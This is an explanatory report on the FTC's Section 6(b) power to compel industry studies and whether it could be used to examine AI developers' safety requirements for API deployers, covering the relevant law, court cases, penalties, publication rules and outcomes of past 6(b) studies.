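# The FTC's Section 6(b) study power and whether it could be used to examine AI developers' safety requirements

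## What is being proposed, and who would be studied?

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to answer written questions about their business, even when nobody suspects them of breaking the law. In February 2024 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed that the FTC use this power to ask companies that build AI models about their safety requirements. These are conditions, meant to prevent harm, that the companies set for other businesses that build products on their models. They might include banned uses, mandatory filters or identity checks.

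The FTC is a US government agency that protects competition and consumers. The FTC says the laws it enforces reach nearly all of commerce, with exceptions that include banks, insurance companies, non-profits and air carriers. Its basic statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, gives the legal tests for "unfair" and "deceptive". A practice is unfair if it does consumers substantial injury, or probably will, and they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to them or to competition do not outweigh it. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or act that is likely to mislead consumers behaving reasonably.

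In an investigation, the FTC privately examines a particular company that may have broken the law, and can then seek an injunction, restitution or sometimes a civil penalty. In a 6(b) study, the FTC sends orders to several companies to understand an industry or a practice, and it can publish what it learns. The FTC's October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are part of an investigation, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). A study can still lead to enforcement later. When the FTC announced a 6(b) study of AI partnerships in January 2024, it noted that findings from such orders can inform later Commission action.

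### My AI, a chatbot with two companies behind it

Snap's messaging app, Snapchat, has a chatbot named My AI, which Snap launched in 2023 using a language model from OpenAI. In March of that year, OpenAI announced that other companies could use the technology behind ChatGPT through an application programming interface (API), which connects two companies' software. When a user messaged My AI, Snap's software sent the message to OpenAI's model through the API and showed the user the model's answer.

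In this arrangement OpenAI is the developer, because it built the model, and Snap is the deployer, because it put the model into a product of its own. ChatGPT is a first-party deployment: OpenAI runs its own product on its own model. My AI is a third-party deployment. One company can play both parts, as Google does when it runs the Gemini chatbot on its Gemini model. (Programmers usually give the name "developer" to anyone who builds on an API, Snap included. In this debate the word covers only the companies that make the models.)

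The split between developer and deployer matters most when something goes wrong. In 2024 a ChatGPT user who received a harmful answer could report it to OpenAI, while a My AI user could report it only to Snapchat, according to the Center for American Progress's *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). OpenAI might have no contact with the My AI user, and a deployer that is breaking the developer's rules has no incentive to pass the complaint along. The user's protection therefore depends on how OpenAI trained the model, what Snap decides to add, and what OpenAI obliges Snap to do, which is the subject of the proposed study.

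### The gap that the Center for American Progress alleged

The proposal appears in the Center for American Progress's *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*. Megan Shahi, the think tank's director of technology policy, was the lead author, with Adam Conner, Nicole Alvarez and Sydney Bryant as co-authors. They argued that developers took "still minimal" safety measures in their own products, such as ChatGPT, and set "almost nonexistent safety requirements" for businesses that used their models through an API.

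In their account, developers train most models before release to refuse requests that violate the developer's usage policy, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. That training is part of the model, so a My AI user benefits from it as much as a ChatGPT user does. In their own products, developers also add filters that users cannot change, and sometimes a button for reporting bad answers. The authors wrote that API customers, by contrast, mostly got an instruction to follow the usage policy and recommended tools that they could ignore.

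Training also cannot catch a violation that lies in the product rather than in any single answer. A deployer that passes off its chatbot as a human customer-service agent violates a rule that all the major developers had written into their policies, even if every reply is polite and accurate. The developer would find out only by checking on its customers or hearing from their users.

The authors thought this urgent because they expected the vast majority of generative AI use to come through APIs. They cited a projection from the research firm Gartner that by 2026 more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI APIs or models, or deployed applications built on them.

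The Center for American Progress relied heavily on published terms, usage policies and help pages for its "almost nonexistent" claim. Those documents show what a developer asks of customers in general, but not whether the developer checks compliance or whether a contract with a customer of Snap's size contains more. The Center acknowledged that enforcement was "impossible to discern" from outside. This weakens the claim as a finding about what developers do in practice, but it is also the best reason for a compulsory study, since the FTC can demand records that a think tank cannot get. Six months later, the Center went back to the policies of six developers and found that none had made the changes it recommended, though some had safety requirements in limited areas. That follow-up addressed its four priorities to the companies rather than to the FTC.

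### What it asked of the FTC

The request to the FTC was one of several. The think tank also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, to cover third-party use in its guidance on AI risk. It wanted an interagency task force to audit the seven companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Congress to decide how developers and deployers should share legal liability.

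It asked the FTC to conduct a 6(b) study and to begin outlining the steps that developers and deployers must take to protect users lawfully, so that neither could push all the responsibility onto the other.

The recommendation is to study "leading generative AI developers," but it does not list which companies should receive orders. Its authors elsewhere counted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the leading American developers, so the phrase probably means those seven. Any guidance would also affect deployers such as Snap, but the proposal does not include them in the study.

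Meta let other businesses download its Llama 2 model and run it on their own machines without an API. But the recommendation to the FTC covers only requirements for "third-party deployers using their APIs." Read literally, it leaves out everyone who downloads a model, even though the Center for American Progress judged the risks of such models to be significantly higher and discussed them in a separate section.

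### A survey or a standard?

The authors described the purpose of the study in two ways, and the difference is larger than it looks.

The summary of the Center for American Progress (CAP) report calls for a study "to understand third-party safety requirements from leading generative AI providers," followed by separate guidance on what developers should require in order to comply with existing law. The recommendation itself gives the study a different purpose, "to determine what kind of safety requirements" developers "should require." The press release, *CAP Report Calls for Greater Safeguards for Generative AI*, also describes the study as determining what developers should require.

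The summary describes a survey of facts, such as whether OpenAI required Snap to run a content filter on My AI, whether anyone at OpenAI checked that the filter was on, and how many API customers OpenAI has cut off for violating its usage policy, and for which violations. A company can answer such questions from its contracts and logs, and the answers are either right or wrong.

To decide whether OpenAI should have required a filter, the FTC would have to choose a standard and apply it. The summary points to existing law, which for the FTC mostly means Section 5. Under Section 5's unfairness test, the Commission would ask whether leaving out the filter was likely to cause substantial injury, whether a Snapchat user could reasonably have avoided that injury, and whether the benefits of looser terms, such as cheaper products or more of them, outweighed the harm. Survey answers would be useful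 evidence on these questions but would not settle them.

The survey and the recommendation would also affect companies differently. Publishing an account of what developers require doesn't change anyone's legal duties. If the FTC says what they ought to require, it is telling companies how it reads the law. That could be a step toward a binding rule, because the FTC can issue rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. Doubt that the FTC has the expertise to write AI safety standards is a serious objection to the recommendation but a weak one to the survey.

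The proposal cites as precedent the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which carried a $5 billion penalty. The FTC acted in part because Facebook had been lax in enforcing its own rules on outside apps, including one through which Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained users' data. The case is a good parallel to AI developers and their API customers, and it suggests that the FTC can hold a company responsible for failing to police the businesses that build on its platform. It supports the idea that developers have duties here, but because it was an enforcement action against a single company, it does little to show that a 6(b) study is the way to work out what those duties are. The FTC's record on data security is similar. According to LawAI, the agency argued in a series of lawsuits that Section 5 requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect consumers'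 data, and most of the cases ended in settlements that required specific security practices.

The two wordings are consistent if the FTC surveys developers first and issues guidance afterward, which is the order in the summary. That order is also more workable, because the Commission would know what developers already require before telling them what is missing.

### Who else has asked, and for what

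Others have called on the FTC to study AI safety, but they have mostly focused on chatbots and their users, especially children, rather than on the terms developers set for API customers.

In November 2024, Melissa Holyoak, a Republican FTC commissioner, said she wanted the agency to review what authority it had to gather information about AI privacy practices regarding children, according to Reuters' *FTC's Holyoak concerned AI collecting children's data* (2024). She later made a more specific request, described in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), for a 6(b) study of how children and teenagers use companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, and how the chatbots affect their friendships and mental health. One reason was press reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing such chatbots without enough protection for young users.

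The FTC began that study in September 2025. OpenAI and Snap both received orders as companies that offer companion products. Commissioner Meador supported the study but had a somewhat different question. He wanted to know whether frontier (the most advanced) AI models behave as news reports and lawsuits alleged, and if so, why. Asking why is close to the API question, because when a deployer's chatbot misbehaves, the fault may lie in the model or in what the deployer did with it.

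Several senators then tried to widen the inquiry. In *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson*, Schiff and Padilla (2025) urged the Commission to cover the full range of harms from chatbots, especially harms to children. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), worried about older adults, asked the FTC in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* to examine whether companion products have guardrails against fraud and scams. They cited an investigation by Reuters and Harvard University that showed how easily chatbots could be manipulated into writing convincing phishing emails.

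A U.S. Senate letter of March 2026 backed the study and singled out internet-connected chatbot toys marketed to young children. This request comes closer than the senators' others to the Center for American Progress's concern. A toy company that puts another firm's model into a doll is a deployer, and it would be worth knowing what the developer required of it. However, the senators' complaint was about the companies that sell the toys.

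Consumer and privacy groups have tended to ask for enforcement rather than studies. In 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 22 other groups filed a complaint asking agencies to hold companies accountable for chatbot characters that pose as therapists.

The closest match in subject is *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. It directly concerns OpenAI's API customers, including those in banking and real estate. But EPIC had already concluded that OpenAI was violating Section 5, through its own conduct and by giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to violate it. EPIC asked for an injunction, deletion of improperly obtained data and models, and mandatory testing and risk monitoring.

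EPIC also judged OpenAI against NIST's risk framework, the AI principles of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a White House blueprint and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It argued that all four were "established public policies" under the FTC Act, which lets the Commission treat such policies as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

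## What can the FTC demand under Section 6(b), and what happens if a company refuses?

Under Section 6(b), the FTC can require almost any company to answer questions under oath about almost any part of its business. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to answer, and the company can owe a penalty of up to $698 a day. Companies have ways to narrow the questions before answering, and the law restricts what the FTC can publish from the answers.

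### Who has to answer, and about what

Section 6(b) dates from the original FTC Act of 1914. The current version, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lets the Commission require reports from "persons, partnerships, and corporations" whose business affects commerce. The Commission can order a single company or a whole class of companies to report.

The FTC can ask about a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management, and relation to other corporations, partnerships, and individuals." That wording easily covers the terms an AI developer sets for its API customers, because those terms are both a business practice and part of the developer's relation to other companies.

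The reports can be annual or special. An annual report is a routine filing that covers much the same information every year. A special report covers whatever else the Commission wants to know, and it is the kind the FTC orders in a 6(b) study. The Commission chooses the form of the report and can require the company to file it under oath. The Commission must allow a "reasonable period" for filing and can grant more time.

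Section 6(b) mentions reports and written answers but not documents. FTC orders often ask for documents anyway, and the Supreme Court enforced such orders in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). The majority reasoned that a company handing over an existing document was only giving the FTC information that the FTC could have made it write out.

Banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers (businesses, such as railroads, that transport goods or passengers for the public) are exempt. But the FTC can still question an exempt company as far as necessary to investigate an industry that is not exempt. A bank that runs its customer-service chat on another company's AI model might therefore have to answer questions in a study of AI developers, though it would not have to in a study of banking.

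Insurance has stronger protection. The FTC can study the insurance business only if a majority of the members of the Senate or House commerce committee agree to request it, and its authority to do so expires at the end of the Congress in which the committee made the request.

### From the vote to the deadline

A 6(b) study begins when the commissioners vote to approve the orders and, usually, a resolution describing the inquiry. The FTC then serves each company with an order that lists the questions, the period they cover and the date the answers are due. The FTC commonly allows 45 days, as it did in its January 2024 study of AI partnerships.

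The next stage is mostly negotiation. The company's lawyers might tell FTC staff that a question is ambiguous, that the company does not keep the records in the requested form, or that five years of data would take months to compile. Staff can agree to a sample, a shorter period or a later deadline.

If they can't agree, the company can petition the Commission to limit or quash (cancel) the order, as the FTC (2025) explained in a memo on its powers. The petition follows the FTC's general rules for investigations, which also cover 6(b) studies, according to the FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice*. A company might reasonably expect to lose, because the Commission itself approved the order. It still has a reason to file, because a court will want to know whether the company raised its objections with the FTC before refusing to answer.

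If a company misses its deadline, the FTC first sends a notice of default. If the company still has not filed 30 days later, it owes a penalty for each further day, and the government can sue to collect it. The FTC can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and the government can seek the order and the penalty in the same lawsuit.

Section 10 of the FTC Act, which sets the daily penalty, also makes it a crime to willfully include a false statement in a required report. The punishment is a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both.

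### What it costs to refuse

Congress set the penalty for not filing at $100 a day in 1914. The maximum is now $698 a day, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. That figure took effect in January 2025 and would normally have risen with inflation a year later, but a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data for October 2025. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts.

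At $698 a day, a full year of refusal costs about $255,000. By comparison, a company can owe up to $53,088 for each violation of a final FTC order against an unlawful practice. A large company could easily afford the daily penalty. It would have more to fear from a court order, because defying one is contempt, and from the publicity of a lawsuit over its refusal.

The St. Regis case shows how long a company can resist an FTC demand. In September 1956 the FTC asked St. Regis, a paper manufacturer, for information about companies it had acquired, to see whether the purchases violated antitrust law. St. Regis complied with a subpoena in 1957, but the FTC then requested more information. After six months of correspondence about that request, the company had supplied two documents.

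In January 1959 the FTC opened a formal investigation and issued six orders for special reports, due in 30 days. St. Regis asked the Commission to withdraw them. The Commission suspended the orders while it considered the request, refused it in May, and issued three more orders in June. It sent notices of default in June and July, and the government sued in September, three years after the FTC's first request. The Supreme Court ruled in December 1961.

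By then the government was seeking penalties on only two of the orders, which contained 134 requests. St. Regis had left 63 of them unanswered. The trial judge struck out 10 of those as too vague to enforce and told the company to answer the other 53, but declined to impose a penalty because the orders were partly defective.

The Supreme Court disagreed about the penalty. It held that a company that ignores an order still owes the penalty even if some of the questions turn out to be invalid, at least if it also defied many valid ones. The Court distinguished this from an honest mistake by a company trying to comply. The penalty ran from 30 days after the first notice of default until February 1961, when the Court paused it. It came to roughly $57,000, which would be about $400,000 at today's maximum rate.

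Three justices dissented. Justice Black thought that St. Regis had a good-faith reason to withhold some of the material, namely its own copies of reports to the Census Bureau. The government had promised companies that census reports were confidential, and another appeals court had held that the FTC could not demand such copies. The majority held that the promise bound only the officials who received the reports. Congress changed the census law the following year to protect the copies, but a company still generally can't refuse to give the FTC other information just because it gave the same information to another agency in confidence.

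St. Regis also complained that it could not challenge the orders in court without running up penalties. It relied on *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927), in which the Supreme Court had refused to let companies block 6(b) orders in advance. But the FTC had not yet sent notices of default in that case, so the companies weren't facing any penalty. The Court told St. Regis that it could have sought a declaratory judgment (a ruling on the parties' rights) during the 30 days after its notice of default. It could also have asked the court to pause the penalties once the government sued. A company with a serious legal objection can therefore get a hearing, but it has to act quickly.

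### How far the courts let the FTC go

Courts were once much more suspicious of such demands. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the FTC wanted the letters and telegrams that two tobacco companies had exchanged with their wholesale customers during 1921. It was not looking for particular letters. Justice Holmes, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, refused to believe that Congress had authorized "fishing expeditions into private papers" in the hope of finding evidence of a crime. He read the statute as giving the FTC access only to documents that were evidence, not to every document a company had.

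That case concerned the FTC's power under Section 9 of the FTC Act to inspect a company's files. The leading case on Section 6(b), the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), is far more favorable to the FTC.

The FTC had earlier ordered Morton Salt, International Salt and 18 other producers to stop certain pricing and sales practices. An appeals court upheld the order with some changes, and the companies filed reports showing how they were complying. A little over four years later, in 1947, the FTC ordered new reports with a complete statement of each producer's prices and terms of sale since January 1944, along with its price lists and the freight rates it used to calculate delivered prices. Some producers filed satisfactory reports. Morton and International replied that they were already complying and doubted that the FTC had the power to ask for the new reports.

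The companies called the demand a fishing expedition, since the FTC had not accused them of any new violation. Justice Jackson assumed they were right but ruled against them anyway. He called "no fishing expeditions" a "colorful and nostalgic slogan" from a time when judges applied the limits on their own powers to government agencies. A court can demand evidence only in connection with a case before it, but Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or "just because it wants assurance" that there hasn't been one.

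The Supreme Court requires that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant to the inquiry. An order that meets these requirements is lawful even if the agency's only motive is "official curiosity."

The FTC can easily meet this test, but it does have limits. Jackson cited *American Tobacco* for the point that an investigation can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to its supposed subject, that it exceeds the agency's power. One of the salt companies had warned that the FTC would next order carmakers to file automobiles as part of their reports. The Court agreed that this would go too far, but declined to say exactly where the limit was. The St. Regis case gives a better idea of what fails in practice, because the trial judge there struck out general requests that did not specify what the company should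 report.

*Morton Salt* is an imperfect precedent for a 6(b) study because the salt companies had already broken the law, and the FTC was checking whether they were doing so again. Jackson's reasoning was broad enough to cover companies with no past violations, but the facts did not require him to decide whether the FTC's power extended to them.

The closer precedent came in the 1970s, when the FTC ordered several hundred of the largest American manufacturers to report their sales, costs and profits separately for each line of business. A company that made both breakfast cereal and toys published combined accounts, so economists could not tell how profitable either industry was. The FTC did not suspect the companies of wrongdoing. Many of them sued, objecting to the cost and to the risk that competitors would learn their secrets. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,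 upheld the orders, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The manufacturers did better in Congress, which in 1980 prohibited the FTC from publishing line-of-business data in any way that would identify the company that supplied it, or from disclosing such data to other federal agencies. Only designated FTC employees, sworn to secrecy, can examine an individual company's report, and they can use the program's information only for statistics. The insurance restriction dates from the same law. But Congress left the general power in Section 6(b) intact, and the line-of-business restrictions do not apply to an ordinary 6(b) study.

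### What the FTC can publish

Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish information from its inquiries when publication is in the public interest. The agency can't publish trade secrets, or commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential.

This rule also dates from 1980. The earlier version protected only trade secrets and customers' names, and otherwise left publication to the FTC's judgment. The U.S. Code no longer mentions customers' names, so a company that wants to keep its customer list out of a report has to show that the list is confidential commercial information, which it often will be.

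If the FTC ordered a developer to hand over its contracts with API customers, the prices would almost certainly be confidential, and a private agreement that lets one customer turn off a safety filter might be too. The FTC could freely quote a usage policy that the developer had posted on its website. The company and the FTC might disagree about whether much of the other material is confidential, such as how many customers the developer suspended last year.

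If the FTC rejects a company's claim that information is confidential, it has to give the company at least 10 days' notice before releasing the information, and the company can go to court to stop the release. An FTC employee who publishes a company's information without the Commission's authority commits a crime. The FTC therefore has good reasons to be cautious, and it often reports totals, averages or ranges for a group of companies, or describes a practice without naming the company that follows it.

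Aggregation is less effective at hiding individual companies' data when a study covers only a few companies. If one developer has most of the API customers in a study, a published total nearly reveals that developer's number. The FTC might have to use a wide range or omit the figure. Readers might learn that only some developers check whether customers follow their rules, but not which ones do, though a deployer choosing between developers would most want to know that.

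The FTC can still name a company when it describes information that isn't confidential, such as something the company has already made public. It can also use confidential information internally to decide what to investigate or what to recommend to Congress.

### Can the FTC use the answers in an enforcement case?

The FTC can use information it collects under Section 6 to help enforce Section 5. The companies in *Morton Salt* disputed this, arguing that Section 6 was only for general economic surveys. The Supreme Court found some evidence that Congress had mainly expected the reports to inform the President, Congress and the Attorney General, but it saw nothing to prevent the FTC from using the information for its other duties. It thought it would be strange to let the FTC collect information for one part of its work and then make it ignore that information in the rest.

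A corporation also can't refuse to answer by invoking the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, which doesn't protect corporations.

The FTC can share a company's confidential answers with federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep the answers confidential and use them only for law enforcement. If a developer admitted to the FTC that it had never enforced its own usage policy, a state attorney general could therefore obtain that answer and investigate too. If the answers contain evidence of a federal crime, the FTC can send them to the U.S. Attorney General.

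This makes the FTC's questions more powerful but probably makes companies less candid. Lawyers who know their client's report could become evidence are likely to answer exactly what the FTC asked and nothing more. When the FTC is studying how an industry works, it might not know enough at first to ask the right questions, so it can miss useful information if companies volunteer little.

When the FTC suspects a particular company, it can use other tools, including the civil investigative demand (CID), which can require testimony as well as documents and written answers.

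### Why many studies stop at nine companies

In 2016 the FTC sent orders to nine companies that assess the security of businesses handling payment cards. In December 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they collected and used personal data. The FTC probably chose nine companies each time because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which is meant to limit how much paperwork the federal government demands from the public.

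The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* explains that the Act applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more "persons," which includes companies. The agency must first publish its plans for comment and get approval from OMB. If it skips the approval, the Act protects anyone who doesn't answer from a penalty. Adding a tenth company without approval could therefore make the whole set of orders much harder to enforce.

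The Act exempts investigations of specific individuals or companies. This exception does not apply to most 6(b) studies, because the Act expressly covers general investigations of a category of companies or "an entire industry," according to *Title 44* of the U.S. Code.

The FTC has gone through the OMB approval process when it wanted information from a larger group of companies. In 2007 it sent OMB proposed orders to food and beverage companies and fast-food restaurants for review (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request*, 2007). When it planned a study of how well its merger settlements had worked, it had to publish two notices inviting comments (FTC, 2015).

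The comment process can improve a study. In 2013 the FTC proposed to question companies that buy patents mainly to demand money from businesses already using the technology, along with other patent owners in the wireless industry. It invited comments in its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request*, then revised its questions in response and held a second comment period, according to *The FTC's 6(b) Study Authority*, a 2019 article from the Disruptive Competition Project, a policy blog backed by the technology industry. People who know an industry can point out questions that no company could answer. But the companies can also see the questions, and lobby against them, long before they receive an order.

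With nine recipients or fewer, the FTC can send its orders as soon as the commissioners vote. The count covers a 12-month period, so the FTC can't easily avoid the limit by sending nine orders in January and nine more in June. Related companies can count separately toward the limit. The Department of Energy's guide to the counting rule, *Ten or More Persons*, counts separately incorporated subsidiaries if the agency can reasonably expect the original recipient to pass the questions on to them. In the 2020 study, Facebook and WhatsApp each received an order even though Facebook owned WhatsApp, so the nine orders reached only eight corporate groups.

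## What have past 6(b) studies produced, and how long did they take?

A modern 6(b) study usually leads to a public staff report, which has taken from under six months to nearly four years. The reports have often revealed practices that outsiders could not see. They have less often led to new laws or business practices, and did so mostly when the FTC asked about a specific practice and someone was already prepared to act on the answer.

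### Two early inquiries and the laws that followed

In February 1917, President Wilson asked the FTC to investigate the food industry. The FTC concluded that five meatpackers (Swift, Armour, Morris, Wilson and Cudahy) had divided livestock purchases among themselves and used their control of stockyards and refrigerated rail cars to hold back competitors. In a 1920 settlement with the Justice Department, the packers agreed to sell their stockyards and leave other grocery lines. A year later Congress passed the Packers and Stockyards Act, which made the Department of Agriculture, not the FTC, responsible for policing the packers.

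In 1928 the Senate told the FTC to investigate the holding companies that controlled electric and gas utilities. FTC staff spent about seven years examining the companies' accounts and found that many had inflated the value of their assets and charged excessive fees to the utilities they owned. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935 and the Natural Gas Act in 1938.

Histories of the FTC credit its investigations with a longer list of laws. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner in 2024 and now the FTC's chairman, cited an account that also includes laws on grain futures trading, radio (1927) and communications (1934). But that account covers laws enacted "in the wake of" investigations, and timing alone is weak evidence that the investigations caused them. There were other possible causes. Farm-state members of Congress were already pushing for a law against the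 meatpackers in 1921, and by 1935 the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire had ruined many small investors.

The evidence of the FTC's influence is strongest for the utilities, because Congress cited the FTC's reports in the text of both laws. The President or the Senate had requested each inquiry. The FTC starts most modern studies itself, so it can't assume that anyone in Congress is waiting for the report.

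### How long the modern studies took

The table counts months from the first orders to the first published findings.

| Study | Orders | Recipients | Findings published | Months | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs | 2001 | Nearly 80 drug companies | July 2002 | About 15 | Congress adopted both main recommendations in 2003 |
| Data brokers | December 2012 | 9 data brokers | May 2014 | 17 | No federal law in that Congress; Vermont and California later required brokers to register |
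| Patent assertion entities | 2014, after a 2013 proposal | 22 patent firms, plus wireless companies | October 2016 | About 24 (36 from the proposal) | No legislation in the next Congress |
| Social media and video streaming | December 2020 | 9 companies | September 2024 | 45 | No federal privacy law in that Congress |
| Pharmacy benefit managers | June 2022 | 6 companies, plus 3 affiliates in 2023 | July 2024 and January 2025 | 25 and 31 | A lawsuit against the first report; a related enforcement case, with settlements in 2026 |
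| Surveillance pricing | July 2024 | 8 companies | January 2025 | Under 6 | A proposed policy statement and new orders in 2026 |
| Personalized pricing | October 2026 | 9 companies | None yet | | Answers due 45 days after each company receives its order |

Data brokers collect and sell information about people, most of whom have never heard of them. FTC staff found that one of the nine brokers they studied had 3,000 categories of data on nearly every American consumer. The staff urged Congress to create a central website where brokers would identify themselves and explain how people could opt out. Congress did not create the site, but Vermont passed a registration law in 2018 and California passed one in 2019.

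FTC staff found two kinds of patent assertion entities, the patent-buying companies that the agency had proposed to question in 2013. One kind negotiated licenses for large collections of patents, often without suing, and earned 80 percent of the revenue in the study. The other filed 96 percent of the lawsuits and usually settled for less than $300,000, roughly what a defendant would spend on the early stages of a case, which suggests that many defendants paid to avoid legal fees. The Disruptive Competition Project considered the report valuable because other researchers could not have obtained the data. Congress did not act on the FTC's proposals for changing patent lawsuits.

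### Social media: nine companies and 45 months

In December 2020 the FTC sent orders to Amazon (for its streaming service Twitch), ByteDance (for TikTok), Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. The orders were broad, asking how the companies collected personal data, chose which ads to show, used algorithms, measured and encouraged user engagement, and treated children and teenagers.

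Commissioner Noah Phillips voted against the orders, arguing that the questions were too scattered, and the companies too different, for the study to produce the information the public needed. He also thought it would take staff away from better work.

The report, *A Look Behind the Screens*, came out in September 2024. Staff found that the companies collected large amounts of data on users and non-users, some of it from data brokers, and could keep it indefinitely. Some did not delete all of a user's data when asked. Many claimed to have no children on their services because children weren't allowed to open accounts, and most treated teenagers much as they treated adults. Staff recommended that Congress pass a comprehensive privacy law and that companies collect less data.

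All five commissioners voted to publish the report, though Ferguson and Holyoak disagreed with parts of it. Holyoak worried that some recommendations could lead companies to restrict lawful speech.

Phillips was at least partly right. Discord complained that the report grouped it with companies whose business was advertising, though it had not run a formal advertising business during the period studied. The companies' answers mostly described 2019 and 2020. By the time staff published them, Elon Musk had bought Twitter and renamed it X, which said it had since overhauled the practices in question. Still, the findings on data deletion and retention were new and useful, because a user who deletes an account cannot check what the company keeps.

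*AI companion bots* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, says that FTC staff often need years to obtain and review the information, write a report and get approval to release it. If the FTC had sent orders to AI developers in February 2024, when the Center for American Progress proposed its study, and had taken 45 months, it would publish the results in November 2027. Many of the models described in the developers' answers would be obsolete by then.

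### Pharmacy benefit managers: two reports, a lawsuit and a settlement

Pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) run prescription drug coverage for employers and insurers. They decide which drugs a plan favors, negotiate rebates from manufacturers and pay pharmacies for filling prescriptions. The three largest, CVS Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, also have affiliated pharmacies, so they set payments for independent pharmacies that compete with theirs.

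The commissioners split 2–2 over a study of pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) in February 2022 but unanimously approved a revised version in June. The FTC gave the six largest PBMs 90 days to answer. More than two years later, staff reported that some still had not turned over all the required documents and data. The FTC could have asked a court to compel them, but instead it published an interim report in July 2024 with the information it had.

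Bloomberg Government's *FTC Express Scripts Order Completes Drug Benefit Manager Overhaul* reports that the three largest PBMs processed roughly 80 percent of the nation's 6.6 billion annual prescriptions. Staff also compared what the three PBMs' affiliated pharmacies received for generic versions of two cancer drugs, Gleevec and Zytiga, with a national average of what pharmacies pay to buy them. Over less than three years, the affiliated pharmacies received nearly $1.6 billion more than the drugs would have cost at that average.

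Holyoak cast the only vote against the report. She objected that staff had not shown that PBMs raised the prices consumers pay, and that two drugs were too few to support conclusions about the industry.

The second interim report, in January 2025, largely fixed the problem of the small sample by examining 51 specialty generic drugs. It found that the affiliated pharmacies received $7.3 billion above the drugs' average purchase cost from 2017 to 2022. Their profit was smaller, because they also had to pay for staff, premises and shipping. The finding is much harder to dismiss as the result of picking two unusual drugs, and all five commissioners voted to publish the report.

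#### The lawsuit against the report

Express Scripts sued the FTC in federal court in Missouri in September 2024 over its report on the pharmacy benefit management industry, accusing the agency of defamation, violating its right to due process and acting arbitrarily, among other claims. According to Goodwin's *Express Scripts Sues FTC Over Report on Pharmacy Benefit Management Industry* (2024), the company asked the court to set the report aside, order the FTC to remove it from its websites and bar FTC Chair Lina Khan from matters involving Express Scripts. The trade publication Legal Dive quoted the company's lawyers as saying the report "followed prejudice and politics, not evidence or sound economics."

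Express Scripts' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) also objected that the FTC had failed to analyze the data the PBMs had produced. This criticism was stronger than the claim of political bias, because the FTC compels companies to supply data in order to analyze it. But the PBMs' own delays were part of the reason staff had incomplete data.

The FTC replied that the report offered only "qualified conclusions" from an unfinished study (Perlman, 2024, *FTC Wants Express Scripts' Defamation Suit Tossed*). The agency kept defending the case after Republicans took over its leadership in 2025 (Koenig, 2025, *Express Scripts, FTC Say Defamation Suit 'Should Proceed'*). In August 2025 the judge denied the FTC's motion to dismiss, but without finally deciding the issues. He paused the case to wait for an appeals court to rule on a separate challenge to the FTC's in-house proceedings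 against the PBMs (MLex, 2025, *US FTC denied dismissal of Express Scripts' defamation claims*).

That ruling never came because the PBMs and the FTC agreed to end the appeal in June 2026, as MLex's *Pharmacy benefit managers, US FTC agree to end appeal* (2026) reported. By then Express Scripts had agreed to give up its suit over the report as part of a wider settlement. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* requires the company to permanently withdraw the suit within seven days of the settlement becoming final. The suit therefore leaves open whether a company can get a court to strike down a 6(b) report.

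The FTC also agreed that any future report based on its study orders to Express Scripts and its affiliate Ascent will summarize the settlement and state that the data predate the company's changes.

#### The insulin case

In September 2024, two months after the first interim report, the FTC sued the three largest PBMs over insulin prices. It alleged that they favored insulins with high list prices and large rebates over cheaper versions of the same drugs. The PBMs kept part of the rebates, while patients paid more if their share of the cost depended on the list price.

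The lawsuit was less closely linked to the study than the timing might suggest. The first report was mostly about how PBMs treated pharmacies, while the lawsuit was about rebates. In fall 2023, the FTC had also opened a law enforcement investigation into the PBMs' treatment of pharmacies, and that December it sent a civil investigative demand to Express Scripts' parent company, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*. The study may have helped the agency understand the industry, but the FTC was using its enforcement tools well before it published any of the study's findings.

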